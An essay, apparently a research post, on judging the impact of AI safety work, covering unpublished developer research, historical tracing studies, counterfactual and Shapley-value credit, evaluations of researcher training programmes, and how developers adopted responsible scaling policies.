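*On closed-door AI safety research*, a post by a participant in the MATS research training programme, argues that developers have commercial reasons to keep safety research to themselves. Customers pay for reliable products, so a good safety method is a selling point. If governments tighten the rules, a company that can already comply gains a head start. A company that found a safeguard too expensive to run might also keep it secret, so that outsiders wouldn't ask why it was not in use. As a parallel, the post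 cites 2025 interviews in which people at self-driving car companies described safety knowledge from crashes as a competitive asset.

The post's direct evidence comes from current and former staff at three developers. Calvin French-Owen wrote of OpenAI in July 2025 that most of its safety work "isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of the research relevant to existential risk is published, though he said he might be unusually good at ignoring pushback. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met such pushback on a few projects. These accounts are compatible, because French-Owen was writing mostly about practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two researchers at Anthropic described considerable freedom to publish,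 but said that teams weigh a paper's value against the effort of writing it.

This is enough to establish that developers keep some safety research internal, which is all the author claims with confidence. The reasons could be innocent. Writing a good paper takes weeks, much engineering work is too routine for a journal, and a description of how to defeat a safeguard could help people who want to defeat it. The author asked only a handful of people, several of them anonymous, and acknowledges that the result isn't perfectly thorough or balanced. The accounts also cover only whether developers publish their own research, not how often they adopt an outsider's method without saying so. Nobody seems to have measured that, so the 30% in the example above is a guess.

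Secrecy can also give a team too much credit, if a company had already built the same detector and told nobody.

### Tracing forward and tracing backward

A checker who tests a theory of change traces forward from a project to whatever followed. She could also trace backward from a result, such as a filter in a chatbot, to find out what went into it. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969) reports a large backward-tracing study of whether the US Department of Defense's spending on research had produced better weapons. The department traced backward because researchers seldom know all the later uses of what they discover, which is also one reason forward tracing misses things.

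Teams of military scientists and engineers searched 20 weapon systems and pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, for technology that older comparable systems had lacked. They asked the engineers who had developed each component where the idea came from, interviewed the person named, and repeated this until they reached the originator. With about three months for each system, they documented 710 "events", each a new idea and the work that first tested it. The office estimated that this was between a third and a half of what a more thorough search would have found.

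In 1967 the project's leaders reported that 91% of the events were technology and 9% were science. They attributed only 0.3% to undirected science, which researchers do to increase knowledge without a particular use in mind. This was unwelcome to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research. *Tracing Long-Term Outcomes of Basic Research Using Citation Networks* recounts that the foundation responded by supporting a study called TRACES, which came to nearly the opposite conclusion.

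| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Starting points | 20 military systems, most with a predecessor to compare | Five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder and the electron microscope |
| Earliest events | 1945 | 1850s |
| Share of events from research with no particular use in mind | 0.3% | About 70% |

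Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. Hindsight covered the 18 years from 1945 to 1963. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering found that directed basic research, aimed at a known problem, took about nine years to reach a weapon system, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Undirected research could therefore appear in the results only if it had been used unusually quickly. The office acknowledged that nobody could draw a valid conclusion from Hindsight about the long-term value of undirected research.

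The TRACES figures give a rough sense of how much it matters how far back a researcher looks. Twenty years before each innovation, 70% of the undirected events had happened, but only 38% of the events aimed at a practical goal had. If 70 of 100 events are undirected and 30 are practical, a researcher who looks back only 20 years sees 21 of the undirected events and about 19 of the practical ones, so the undirected share falls from 70% to 53%. Some of the 30 were late-stage development, which would lower that share a little further.

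That one choice of date causes a large drop, but the figure is still far above 0.3%. Other differences must explain the rest. Hindsight excluded everything that an older system already used, and an upgraded missile probably draws less on recent science than a new invention does. In TRACES, the researchers for each technology classified their own events without detailed common rules. Both studies counted events without weighing their importance. The Hindsight report acknowledges that where basic research did contribute to a weapon system, its value was "comparatively great", as with solid-state electronics.

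A checker who traces the work behind a chatbot's filter back three years will find that mostly the company's own engineers did it, but if she goes back fifteen years she may find mostly university research. She should decide how many years to cover before she starts, and report how the answer changes if she doubles that number. If a project promised results within three years, a short period is right for testing that promise, but a lack of results in that time can't show that the research was useless.

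Backward tracing also misses failures, because it starts from things that came into use. A study of successful weapons would not start from the Navaho missile, which never entered service, even though the Hindsight office called it a most prolific source of useful technology. If 45 of 50 detector papers led to nothing, a forward check of all 50 would show it. But a researcher tracing backward isn't looking for any particular project, so finding a paper among the sources of a filter is stronger evidence of influence than a link found by the paper's own team when it went looking for one.

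Two teams can trace the same history and largely agree about it. When separate groups studied the Mark 46 torpedo, one investigated almost 40% more events, and its list included about 90% of the other group's. Classifying the events is less reliable. In medicine, Comroe and Dripps reported that 40% of the papers essential to later clinical advances did not have a clinical aim. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, an article critical of animal research, quotes a later attempt that used a revised method and put basic research at between 2% and 21%. All such studies take a great deal of expert labour, and the Hindsight teams also had the advantage of approaching military contractors on behalf of the contractors' largest customer.

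One Hindsight team reported that companies were happy to supply records of their contributions, while government laboratories had often lost the staff, files or motivation to do so. The team attributed the companies' enthusiasm to the profit motive. Someone checking an AI safety project may find the same pattern. A start-up that sells safety tools may answer within the hour, while a university group whose student left in 2023 may never answer.

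### What an outsider could learn about 23 grants

At least one review in AI safety has tested how much can be learned from public information. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed two rounds of grants from a fund that supports AI safety and related work, at least two years after each grant. He searched briefly for each recipient on Google and two online forums, contacted few people, and compared what he found with what the fund had hoped for.

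| Result | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If the six grants with little public information also succeeded, the figure would be 74%. Measured by money, the range is wider, from 41% to 76%, because those six grants were larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the rest. Sempere first took the lack of information as a sign of failure. He changed his mind after following up on some of the grants and learning that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

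The ratings also cover only the early steps of a project's route to impact. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, received a grant of $39,000. His average audience rose from about 20,000 views to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. Sempere added that the videos' impact probably depends on whether they produce researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which was still uncertain. A community centre in Moscow received $50,000 and a rating of "as successful as expected", based largely on its organiser's own account because its website was in Russian. If a grantee had changed plans, a similarly valuable result could count as success. This is fair to the grantee, but it makes the ratings a poor test of whether the original route happened.

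Although the review was a quick search by one person, it sorted most of the grants into rough groups and gave the fund's managers findings they could dispute. It provided little information about uptake or outcomes, and it did not estimate what the grantees would have done without the money.

Only the totals and two worked examples are public. Sempere wrote assessments of every grant he rated and showed them to some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found them at least somewhat useful. He withheld them because a bad review could distress people who had taken a reasonable risk, or lead others to treat them badly, and because his judgements were speculative enough that some would be wrong. Those are good reasons for protecting private individuals who never agreed to a public review. But readers can't see which grants he counted as failures, so they can't tell whether his standard was strict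 or lenient.

### Who should do the audit

Sempere also left out five grants worth $195,000 because of what he saw as a conflict of interest. Counting them as unknowns widens the range for success from 48–74% to 39–79%. Such conflicts are hard to avoid in a small field, where anyone who knows enough to judge whether a detector paper shaped a product has probably worked with its authors, competed with them or applied to the same funder.

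It is hard for an evaluator to have both access and independence. The Hindsight office used its own staff because it expected companies to be less open with a private contractor than with a government agency, and it was probably right. But this meant the department was judging its own spending. It concluded that it had directly or indirectly supported 95% of the research its weapons used, and that it would therefore keep asking for research money. The National Science Foundation had just as much at stake in TRACES. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit Hindsight in advance. Whether or not that is fair, each agency paid for a study that supported its own budget, and neither study convinced people who favoured the other.

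A funder is well placed to check whether a project's route to impact happened, because it holds the dated application and the grantee's progress reports, and can require the grantee to answer a few questions as a condition of funding. But it also chose the project, so a route that failed reflects badly on its judgement. If it keeps its evaluations private, donors and other funders can't learn from them, and nobody outside can tell whether it rates its grants honestly. Sempere was surprised that neither the Long-Term Future Fund nor one of its large donors had carried out a review like his.

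In response to the review, the head of EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that readers on a public forum rated highly enough, regardless of its conclusions. He worried that payment would otherwise encourage reviewers to write what the fund wanted to hear. His scheme would reduce that pressure, but it would also give reviewers a reason to please the forum's readers, who include many of the grantees and their friends.

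The funder would do better to pay a fixed fee in advance to an auditor who neither receives its grants nor hopes to. The grant agreement should state which verdicts will become public, so that nobody faces a review they did not agree to. Publishing verdicts on links, such as "no company built the detector by June 2025", is kinder and more useful than grading people. Grantees should be able to correct errors of fact and publish a reply, but not to stop publication. Even this auditor will have some ties to the field, so she should list them, and a second person should judge a sample of the same links without seeing her verdicts.

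## What would have happened without the project

An auditor can confirm that company A built the detector, find the team's paper in a design document, and still not know how much the paper changed. Without it, the engineers might have kept their keyword filter for years, or they might have found a similar paper a month later. The counterfactual difference is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without the project. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes it like this:

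Counterfactual impact = value of the world − value of the world without the agent

The second term must account for how other people would have acted without the project. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity spends $1 million on mosquito nets. If it hadn't, a government agency would have spent $500,000 on the same nets, but the agency instead spent that money on something half as valuable. The charity therefore made a difference of $1 million − $500,000 + $250,000 = $750,000. If the charity's commitment had instead attracted $400,000 that another funder would have spent on something half as valuable, the difference would be $1 million + $400,000 − $200,000 = $1.2 million. Someone who assumed that everyone else would have made the same choices without the charity would calculate $1 million in both cases.

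### When somebody else would have done it

Suppose the paper shaped the detector, but a rival team published a paper a month later that would have led the same engineers to the same design. The first paper caused the detector but made almost no difference to whether the company has one. Philosophers call this preemption. In David Lewis's 1973 theory, one event causes another, roughly, if the second would not have happened without the first, or if a chain of such steps connects them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* recounts that doubts about how the theory handled preemption led Lewis to revise it fairly radically.

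An outcome is overdetermined if several causes were each enough to bring it about. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus at around the same time, so mathematics would have lost very little if one of them had not. For that reason, *Leading The Parade*, an essay on whether researchers only do slightly early what others would have done anyway, treats Newton's calculus as clearly not counterfactual. A checker can look for the same sign, such as two detector papers published within a few months of each other. The absence of a second paper is weaker evidence the other way, because a rival may have dropped her own project after seeing the first paper. Her earlier grant application would still show what she had planned.

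A project that turns out to have made no difference was not necessarily a mistake. *Cooperative or competitive altruism* gives the example of the AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators in various Western countries approved in December 2020. If any one of them had failed, there would still have been two, but nobody knew beforehand which would work. If each had an independent 50% chance, the chance that a given vaccine would be the only success was 0.5³, or 12.5%, which could easily justify paying for it. Adding up these chances for all three vaccines gives only 37.5%, well below the 87.5% chance that at least one would work. An audit should therefore report both the difference the project actually made and the difference its funder could reasonably have expected.

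### What six months are worth

Often somebody else would have done the work later. The detector in the earlier example stopped 90 harmful requests a day. Say company A would have built an equally good one six months later, and that something better replaces either version at the end of the fifth year. Over five years the detector stops about 164,000 harmful requests. Company A's version would have stopped all but the roughly 16,000 from the first six months, so a team that claims the full total overstates its impact tenfold.

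GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) checks a claim of this kind in global health. In January 2022 GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, recommended a $5 million grant to the health organisation PATH. PATH was to help Ghana, Kenya and Malawi introduce a malaria vaccine in certain regions in January 2023, a year earlier than GiveWell expected without the grant. GiveWell credited the grant only with the difference, or "wedge", between the vaccine coverage that followed and the coverage it would have expected with the later start.

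To test the assumption of a one-year gain, GiveWell asked the organisations that would have handled the later rollout. The head of the malaria programme at Gavi, which supplied the doses, said January 2024 was a conservative estimate of the earliest start without the grant. Staff at the World Health Organization also thought January 2024 was likely, but said the last quarter of 2023 might have been possible. Vaccination began in Malawi in November 2022, in Ghana in February 2023 and in Kenya in March 2023. The gain was therefore 10 to 14 months if vaccination would otherwise have started in January 2024, and 7 to 11 months if it would have started in October 2023.

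GiveWell's evidence came from people who knew the alternative plan and had not received the grant, which is about as good as such evidence gets without an experiment. GiveWell still regretted not speaking to anyone in the three countries, where the decisions would have been made. When it looked back on about $45 million of similar grants, it remained highly uncertain whether they had worked, because it was hard to know what would have happened without them. An AI safety team could use the same method by asking company A's engineers when their own detector had been due.

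A 
head start of a few months can make a difference of years. If company A finalizes its design in March and doesn't reopen it for three years, a paper that arrives in February instead of August may influence the design three years sooner. To claim that effect, the team needs evidence of the March deadline. A head start can also do harm, and part of the argument over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training models on people's ratings, is about what developers would have done without it.

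### Dividing the credit for a clause

Two groups campaign for a clause in a bill, and the clause is worth 100 units of benefit. If either group alone would have secured it, removing one changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual difference of 0. If the clause needed both groups, removing either one loses all 100 units, so each has a counterfactual difference of 100 and their claims add up to 200.

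| | Either group was enough | The clause needed both |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's counterfactual difference | 0 | 100 |
| Group B's counterfactual difference | 0 | 100 |
| Sum of the two claims | 0 | 200 |
| Difference made by the pair | 100 | 100 |
| Shapley value of each group | 50 | 50 |

Each group's figure estimates how the outcome would have differed if only that group had been absent, so the figures can all be correct without adding up to the total impact. They become misleading when a funder adds them together, or when groups competing for credit for a law each report all of it as their own.

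The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, divides the total so that the shares do add up. Imagine the groups joining the campaign one at a time, and write down how much each adds when it joins. If either was enough, whichever comes first adds 100 and the other adds 0. If the clause needed both, the first adds 0 and the second 100. Averaged over the two possible orders, each group gets 50 in both cases. For n participants, the share of participant i is:

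φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S is any set of participants that leaves out i, |S| is the number of participants in it, and v(S) is what that set would achieve by itself. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the participants in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is what i adds by joining S. Participants who contribute equally get equal shares, and anyone who never adds anything gets none.

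Sempere recommends the Shapley value partly because people who each maximize their own counterfactual difference can end up with a worse result overall. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15, or each fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. The joint project needs both donors, so each one's counterfactual difference is 15 there and only 10 in a separate project. Both therefore join, and the world gets 15 instead of 20. Each donor's Shapley value would be 7.5 in the joint project and 10 in a separate one, so donors who maximized it would choose the separate projects. But counterfactual difference does lead to the right choice once the others' choices are fixed. If one donor has irrevocably paid into the joint project, the other should pay too, since her $1,000 then adds 15 there and only 10 elsewhere.

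In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, Parfit (1984) rejects treating each person's contribution as a share of the total, and judges an act by the difference it makes compared with the alternatives. He adds that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if the harm would have happened without that one act. For a benefit, the corresponding figure in the table is the difference the pair makes together, which is 100 in both columns.

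The Shapley value is a way to divide credit among people who worked on something together, but it doesn't show whether a funder should renew a grant. Each group's Shapley value is 50 whether the clause needed both groups or either one was enough. Yet by dropping one group, the funder would have lost everything in the first case and nothing in the second.

The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a participant. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity's reminders raise the number of people vaccinated in an Indian state by 500,000. If the government counts as one participant, the charity's share is 250,000. If it counts as ten organisations, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, though the charity did the same work. In *Shapley values II*, Sempere (2020) outlines an impossibility theorem for dividing credit, similar to Arrow's theorem about voting, and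 concludes that every method has some unsatisfactory feature. A report for a funder should therefore state the counterfactual difference first, and give a Shapley value only with a list of the participants.

### What a job placement shows

Training programmes for AI safety researchers usually take people already interested in the field and give them a mentor or a course for a few weeks or months, in the hope that they will go on to work in it. Funders have spent at least $70 million on these programmes. In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in the programmes audited what 17 of them had published about their results.

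| What the programme had done | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Published any comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Fixed its measures of success before a cohort began | 0 |
| Published a full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Published the response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Published caveats beside its headline figure | 2 |

BlueDot Impact, which had raised $35 million, reported that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but didn't define an impactful role or explain how it arrived at the figure. Every programme that mentioned a counterfactual had only asked its participants what would have happened without the programme.

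The audit covers only public information, so the zero in the first row means only that no comparison was public. Staff at MATS, one of the larger programmes, replied that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without sharing the results.

A placement adds a researcher to the field only if the person would not have entered it anyway and the employer would not have filled the post with someone equally good. If a programme places 100 graduates in AI safety jobs and 70 would have entered the field without it, only 30 entered because of it. If employers would have filled 18 of those 30 posts just as well, the programme has added 12 researchers, and a headline figure of 100 placements overstates its effect by a factor of about eight.

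Sempere's hiring calculation illustrates the second condition. If three equally qualified people who would otherwise be idle apply for one post worth 100, each applicant's counterfactual difference is 0, because either of the others could do the job. The employer's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is about 8. By either measure, a programme that trained the person hired can hardly claim the full 100.

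None of the 17 programmes had published evidence about the second condition. The closest evidence the auditor found was from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which noted that 15 of its headhunting placements went to candidates the employer wasn't otherwise considering. Employers could answer most of the question when they hire, by saying who else was in the final round and what they would have done if the person hired had not applied.

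How much this matters depends on which people the field lacks. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed its hiring needs, found shortages of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers, and estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research programmes in 2026. If that is roughly right, a typical junior post has several good applicants and the second condition will often fail. A programme may also save employers the work of screening candidates, or introduce people who later found an organisation together. The two conditions leave out these benefits, which are separate routes to impact.

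### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project for a few weeks. Arb Research, a consultancy, assessed the camp at the organisers' request and tried to estimate how many participants would not have become safety researchers without it.

Arb Research surveyed people from every camp, but only 24 replied, about a tenth of all participants, so it also looked up the careers of all 101 people in its sample from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but did so afterwards, not counting their camp project. Arb Research then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left 8 people, or 7.9%, who had plausibly changed direction after the camp.

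The final estimate, given a 70% probability, was that 5–10% of participants become researchers because of the camp. With so few people, chance alone could account for a wider range, since a standard 95% interval for 8 out of 101 runs from about 4% to 15%. Four of the 24 survey respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start. If none of the participants who ignored the survey would have said the same, the share is 4 out of 249, or 1.6%.

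The study has no comparison group of similar people who didn't attend the camp. Excluding participants with research experience is a sensible correction, but it could overstate or understate the camp's effect. A newcomer keen enough to give up her weekends for a safety project may well have found another way into the field, while an experienced AI researcher may have moved into safety only because of the camp. Arb Research acknowledges the first problem, noting that the camp draws people who are already interested.

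The estimated cost per new researcher depends heavily on which figures one pairs. With 100 participants a year, the calculation gives:

| Annual budget | If 5% become researchers | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

Arb Research's headline of $12,000–30,000 pairs the small budget with the low rate and the large budget with the high rate. The other two pairings extend the range to $6,000–60,000, and the 1.6% rate would raise it to about $37,500–188,000. By comparison, Arb Research found that grants for learning the field cost about $53,000 a year per person. It also warns that extra researchers won't advance the field if money is what the field lacks.

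The report has clear conflicts of interest. The organisers commissioned it, one of its two authors had taken part in early camps, and it uses Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb Research, as its example of a typical researcher the camp produced. The organisers say that Leech stood back and chose a lead evaluator with no ties to the camp. The report itself includes the 1.6% figure and lists its own weaknesses. Among the programmes in the 2026 audit, only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. It had also struggled to raise money, as MATS staff pointed out, and a well-funded programme has less reason to pay for such an assessment.

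### The MATS alumni survey

MATS places researchers with experienced mentors for a few months and pays them a stipend. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those, 78% were working on alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend), either in a job or independently.

A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 said in the survey that they were doing such work. The true share would be 36% if none of the 85 who didn't respond were doing such work, and 90% if all of them were. It is probably well inside that range, but people whose careers went badly have less reason to answer. MATS has since begun tracing where each alumnus works, which would remove most of the uncertainty.

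The counterfactual question was about publications, and the share who said theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS was also 78%. Combining the two answers hides most of the information. If "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" a 70% chance, 78 such answers could represent anywhere from about 16 to about 55 extra publications, depending on how many people chose each word. The most common kind of publication was a post on the online forum LessWrong, and saying that a post would not have happened is a much smaller claim than saying that its author would not be in the field.

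Some alumni said MATS had brought forward a publication, 10% by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. These answers are more useful because a checker can estimate the value of the months gained, but they still depend on alumni guessing what they would have done without MATS.

The survey also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. The 2026 audit treats this as a sign that MATS may be selecting people who would have entered the field anyway and reporting their success as its own. The figure does suggest unusual motivation, but it is weak evidence about what alumni would have done without a place, because someone might also work unpaid if she believed the programme was her only way into the field.

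The strongest testimony is specific. One respondent wrote that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Investigators could test this claim about Apollo, a well-known AI safety organisation, by asking its founders how they met and what else they were planning. But in Arb Research's survey, people from AI Safety Camp also named Apollo as a later project involving collaborators from the camp. If Apollo needed both programmes, each could truthfully claim that Apollo would not exist without it, and a funder who added the two reports together would count Apollo twice.

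### Applicants just above and below the line

The 2026 audit proposed comparing applicants who scored just above a programme's cut-off with those who scored just below it. Programmes already have the information this requires, since most of them give each applicant a numerical score and reject the large majority. Someone who scored 71 when the cut-off was 70 is probably much like someone who scored 69. Comparing everyone accepted with everyone rejected would overstate the programme's effect, because the accepted applicants were stronger to begin with. Social scientists have used this method, called regression discontinuity, to study early-career research grants and start-up accelerators.

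The effect at the cut-off c is the gap between two averages:

τ = lim (x ↓ c) E[Y | X = x] − lim (x ↑ c) E[Y | X = x]

X is the application score and Y is the outcome, such as whether the applicant works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. The first term is the average outcome as scores approach the cut-off, c, from above, and the second is the average as they approach it from below. In practice, an analyst fits a line to the outcomes on each side and measures the gap between the lines at c.

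If 70% of accepted applicants and 25% of rejected ones end up in AI safety, the naive gap is 45 percentage points. Among applicants just above and just below the acceptance cutoff, the figures might be 60% and 45%, so being accepted raises the chance of ending up in AI safety by 15 points. Some accepted applicants turn down their place, and some below the cutoff get in from a waiting list. If 80% of those just above the cutoff attend and 5% of those just below do, acceptance raises attendance by 75 points. The effect of attending is then 15 ÷ 0.75, or 20 points, for people whose attendance depended on the decision. Many applicants just below the cutoff will also have joined another programme, so the comparison is often between this programme and their next choice.

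The design works only if the line decides who gets in and nobody moves favourites above it. That may be a problem for MATS, where mentors choose their own researchers. Within a few points of a line, though, scores seem to be very noisy. When one senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior researchers and then rated them again later, the average change was only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37.

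Small numbers are the main obstacle. Even a simple randomised comparison needs about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 60%, and regression discontinuity needs more because it also has to estimate the slopes. The audit put MATS cohorts at 60 people, while LASR Labs, a smaller London programme, takes 12 to 16. With 20 people on each side of the line, a measured effect of 15 points would come with a 95% interval from about −16 to +46, which is too wide to show whether the programme had an effect.

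Pooling data from several programmes would help. If ten programmes each had ten applicants just above their cut-off and ten just below in each round, two rounds would provide 200 applicants on each side. The analysts would measure every score as a distance from that programme's cut-off, allow for differences between programmes, and estimate one average effect. This would not show which of the ten programmes works best. The programmes would need applicants' consent, or another lawful basis for using their scores, and the analysts should publish their definition of success before they see any outcomes.

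Even a perfect estimate would cover only the first condition for a placement. If 100 people just above the line and 100 just below it compete for the same 105 jobs, 60 of the first group and 45 of the second might get one with the programme. Without it, 52 or 53 people in each group might have got one. The comparison would show an effect of 15 percentage points, even though the field would have had just as many researchers without the programme. Employers' answers are therefore as important as the scores.

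### What the programmes reply

MATS staff replied to the audit that their goal is to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, and that being the only reason someone gets hired is not the main point. They said every cohort matters because AI may match human abilities in general within a few years. They added that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

Getting people into jobs sooner is a legitimate aim, and shorter timelines make each month saved more valuable. A programme with this aim should measure the months it saves, and it can easily compare the time from application to first job for applicants on either side of a cut-off. Urgency is a good reason not to wait years for a new trial, but it doesn't justify leaving old application scores unused, since analysing them would delay no one and change no cohort. A funder who expects only a few more rounds also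 has fewer chances to correct a mistake.

Some commenters suggested going further and admitting people by lottery for one round. MATS objected that its mentors are volunteers who want to work only with the strongest candidates, so admitting weaker ones could waste the time of the scarcest people in the field. This objection is sound against a lottery among all good applicants, but much weaker against a lottery for only the last ten places, where the ranking is mostly noise, as long as applicants know the rules in advance and mentors agree to them. It doesn't apply to looking back at old scores, which requires no lottery.

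Most of the benefit may come from a few exceptional people. Someone who had worked on ML4Good, another training programme, guessed that the best three participants out of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. A comparison at the cut-off would never include them. The auditor replied that exceptional applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded anyway. Neither had data, and both could be right. A funder can use the cut-off result to decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but not to decide whether the programme should exist. For the top few, interviews and dated records of their earlier plans are probably the best evidence of what they would have done without the programme.

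MATS staff also doubted that an independent evaluator would necessarily do better than a specialist grantmaker. They argued that the final benefit can't be observed in the short term and that even experts disagree about which research helps. They later agreed that an independent team with enough expertise would obviously be preferable, but said that such people are hard to hire. Judging whether an alumna's research is any good does take expertise, but a careful outsider can use public profiles and a few emails to find out whether she works in AI safety, when she started and who else wanted the job. ML4Good published its own assessment within days of the audit, with a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and said it would try to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

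## Adoption by developers: the case of safety frameworks

Most researchers who enter the field through a training programme can reduce risk only if a developer adopts something they produce. People use "adopt" for anything from praising an idea in a speech to delaying a product because of it, so a checker needs to record what the developer did.

| Grade | What the developer does | Typical evidence |
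|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | Speaks well of the practice | A talk, a blog post or a citation |
| Promised in writing | Publishes a commitment to it | A dated policy |
| Put into practice | Does it | A system card, an outside test or staff testimony |
| Decisive when costly | Does it when that means losing time or money | A release or training run that the company held back |
| Kept over time | Still does it after products, managers and competitors have changed | Later policies and system cards |

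A developer can reach these grades out of order. For example, it may run a detector for a year before it promises anything. "Decisive when costly" is the hardest grade to establish. Suppose company A promises to hold back any model that fails a misuse test. If every model passes, the company has kept its promise, but nobody has learned whether it would hold back a model that failed. If a model fails and its release slips by a month, the checker has to find out whether the promise caused the delay or the engineers needed the month anyway.

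Safety frameworks are a good case for trying out the grades because developers publish them with dates and have rewritten them several times. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI also had to decide what to do about their most demanding promises.

### What METR proposed in 2023

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), when it was still called ARC Evals. Under such a policy, if a model could guide a terrorist through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to block that use before releasing the model. It would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft before building more such models.

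METR expected developers to work hard on protections because they could not build more capable models without them. It also expected more than one developer to have a reasonably strong policy "a few months from now". Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies, and regulators could later draw on practices that companies had already tried. METR thought widespread adoption would reduce the risk of catastrophe significantly, though not enough without regulation.

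One of METR's five components of a good policy was whether the developer was prepared to stop improving its models if it couldn't strengthen its protections quickly. METR also suggested an exception for some scenarios, where a developer might carry on if it had tried everything else and believed its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous. It should then tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

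METR edited the page a month later because some readers thought it offered these policies as a substitute for regulation. The edited page links to the original, so a checker can see what changed.

### How Anthropic and Karnofsky restated it

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and explained how it had hoped the first would work. The policy would push Anthropic's staff to build safeguards, and other companies would introduce similar policies. When a model reached a dangerous level of capability, evidence of this would help persuade companies and governments to act. By the time the required safeguards were too hard for one company to implement alone, governments would see the danger and help.

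This is a reconstruction, written after the company knew the results. METR's text from 2023 supports much of it, especially the hopes for internal pressure, imitation and regulation. The idea that each threshold would be an opportunity to persuade others is much less prominent there.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea and later led the rewriting at Anthropic, describes three goals: putting pressure on companies to build protections, giving regulators practices to copy, and increasing agreement about the risks. He says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal.

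The versions of Anthropic's policy differ most on when the company may proceed without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to call the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without such safeguards. The first version allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

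Anthropic did promise to pause unilaterally, with an exception that was narrow in 2023 and fairly wide later. Karnofsky points out that the company could always revise the policy, but he accepts that Anthropic gave the impression that it had bound itself. His account of what the designers hoped for may well be accurate, but a checker should still test the promise, because it was in the published text and many people relied on it.

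### Internal pressure for safeguards

Anthropic counts this link as a success. Its main example is its ASL-3 safeguards, which are for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. The company switched on these safeguards, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, in May 2025.

Karnofsky makes the stronger, causal claim that Anthropic would not have defended its models so well against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) without something very much like the RSP. He says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy. Many teams with other work then had to help put them into products. Engineers had to keep the running costs down, somebody had to deal with customers whose innocent requests had failed, and partner companies that sold access to the models had to run the same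 classifiers. A public goal with the leadership's support made it easier to get these groups to cooperate.

He was in a good position to know. He began advising on the policy about a year after Anthropic adopted it, and made it his main job there in January 2025. But he also helped invent the policy, and he was defending a new version that relies on the same kind of pressure. Some of what he says goes against his interests, which makes him more believable. He is unsure whether the jailbreak work deserved all the effort it got, and he calls the policy's effect on security mixed.

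Suppose a checker thinks Karnofsky would make this claim 90% of the time if it were true and 45% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a prior of 50% rises to 67%. A planning document that predates the classifiers and names the policy as the reason for building them would raise the probability much further.

Without the policy, Anthropic might also have built weaker defences or built them later. OpenAI set out stronger biological safeguards in June 2025, which suggests that developers with similar models were moving towards similar defences. But OpenAI had its own framework by then, so its behaviour can't show what a developer without one would have done.

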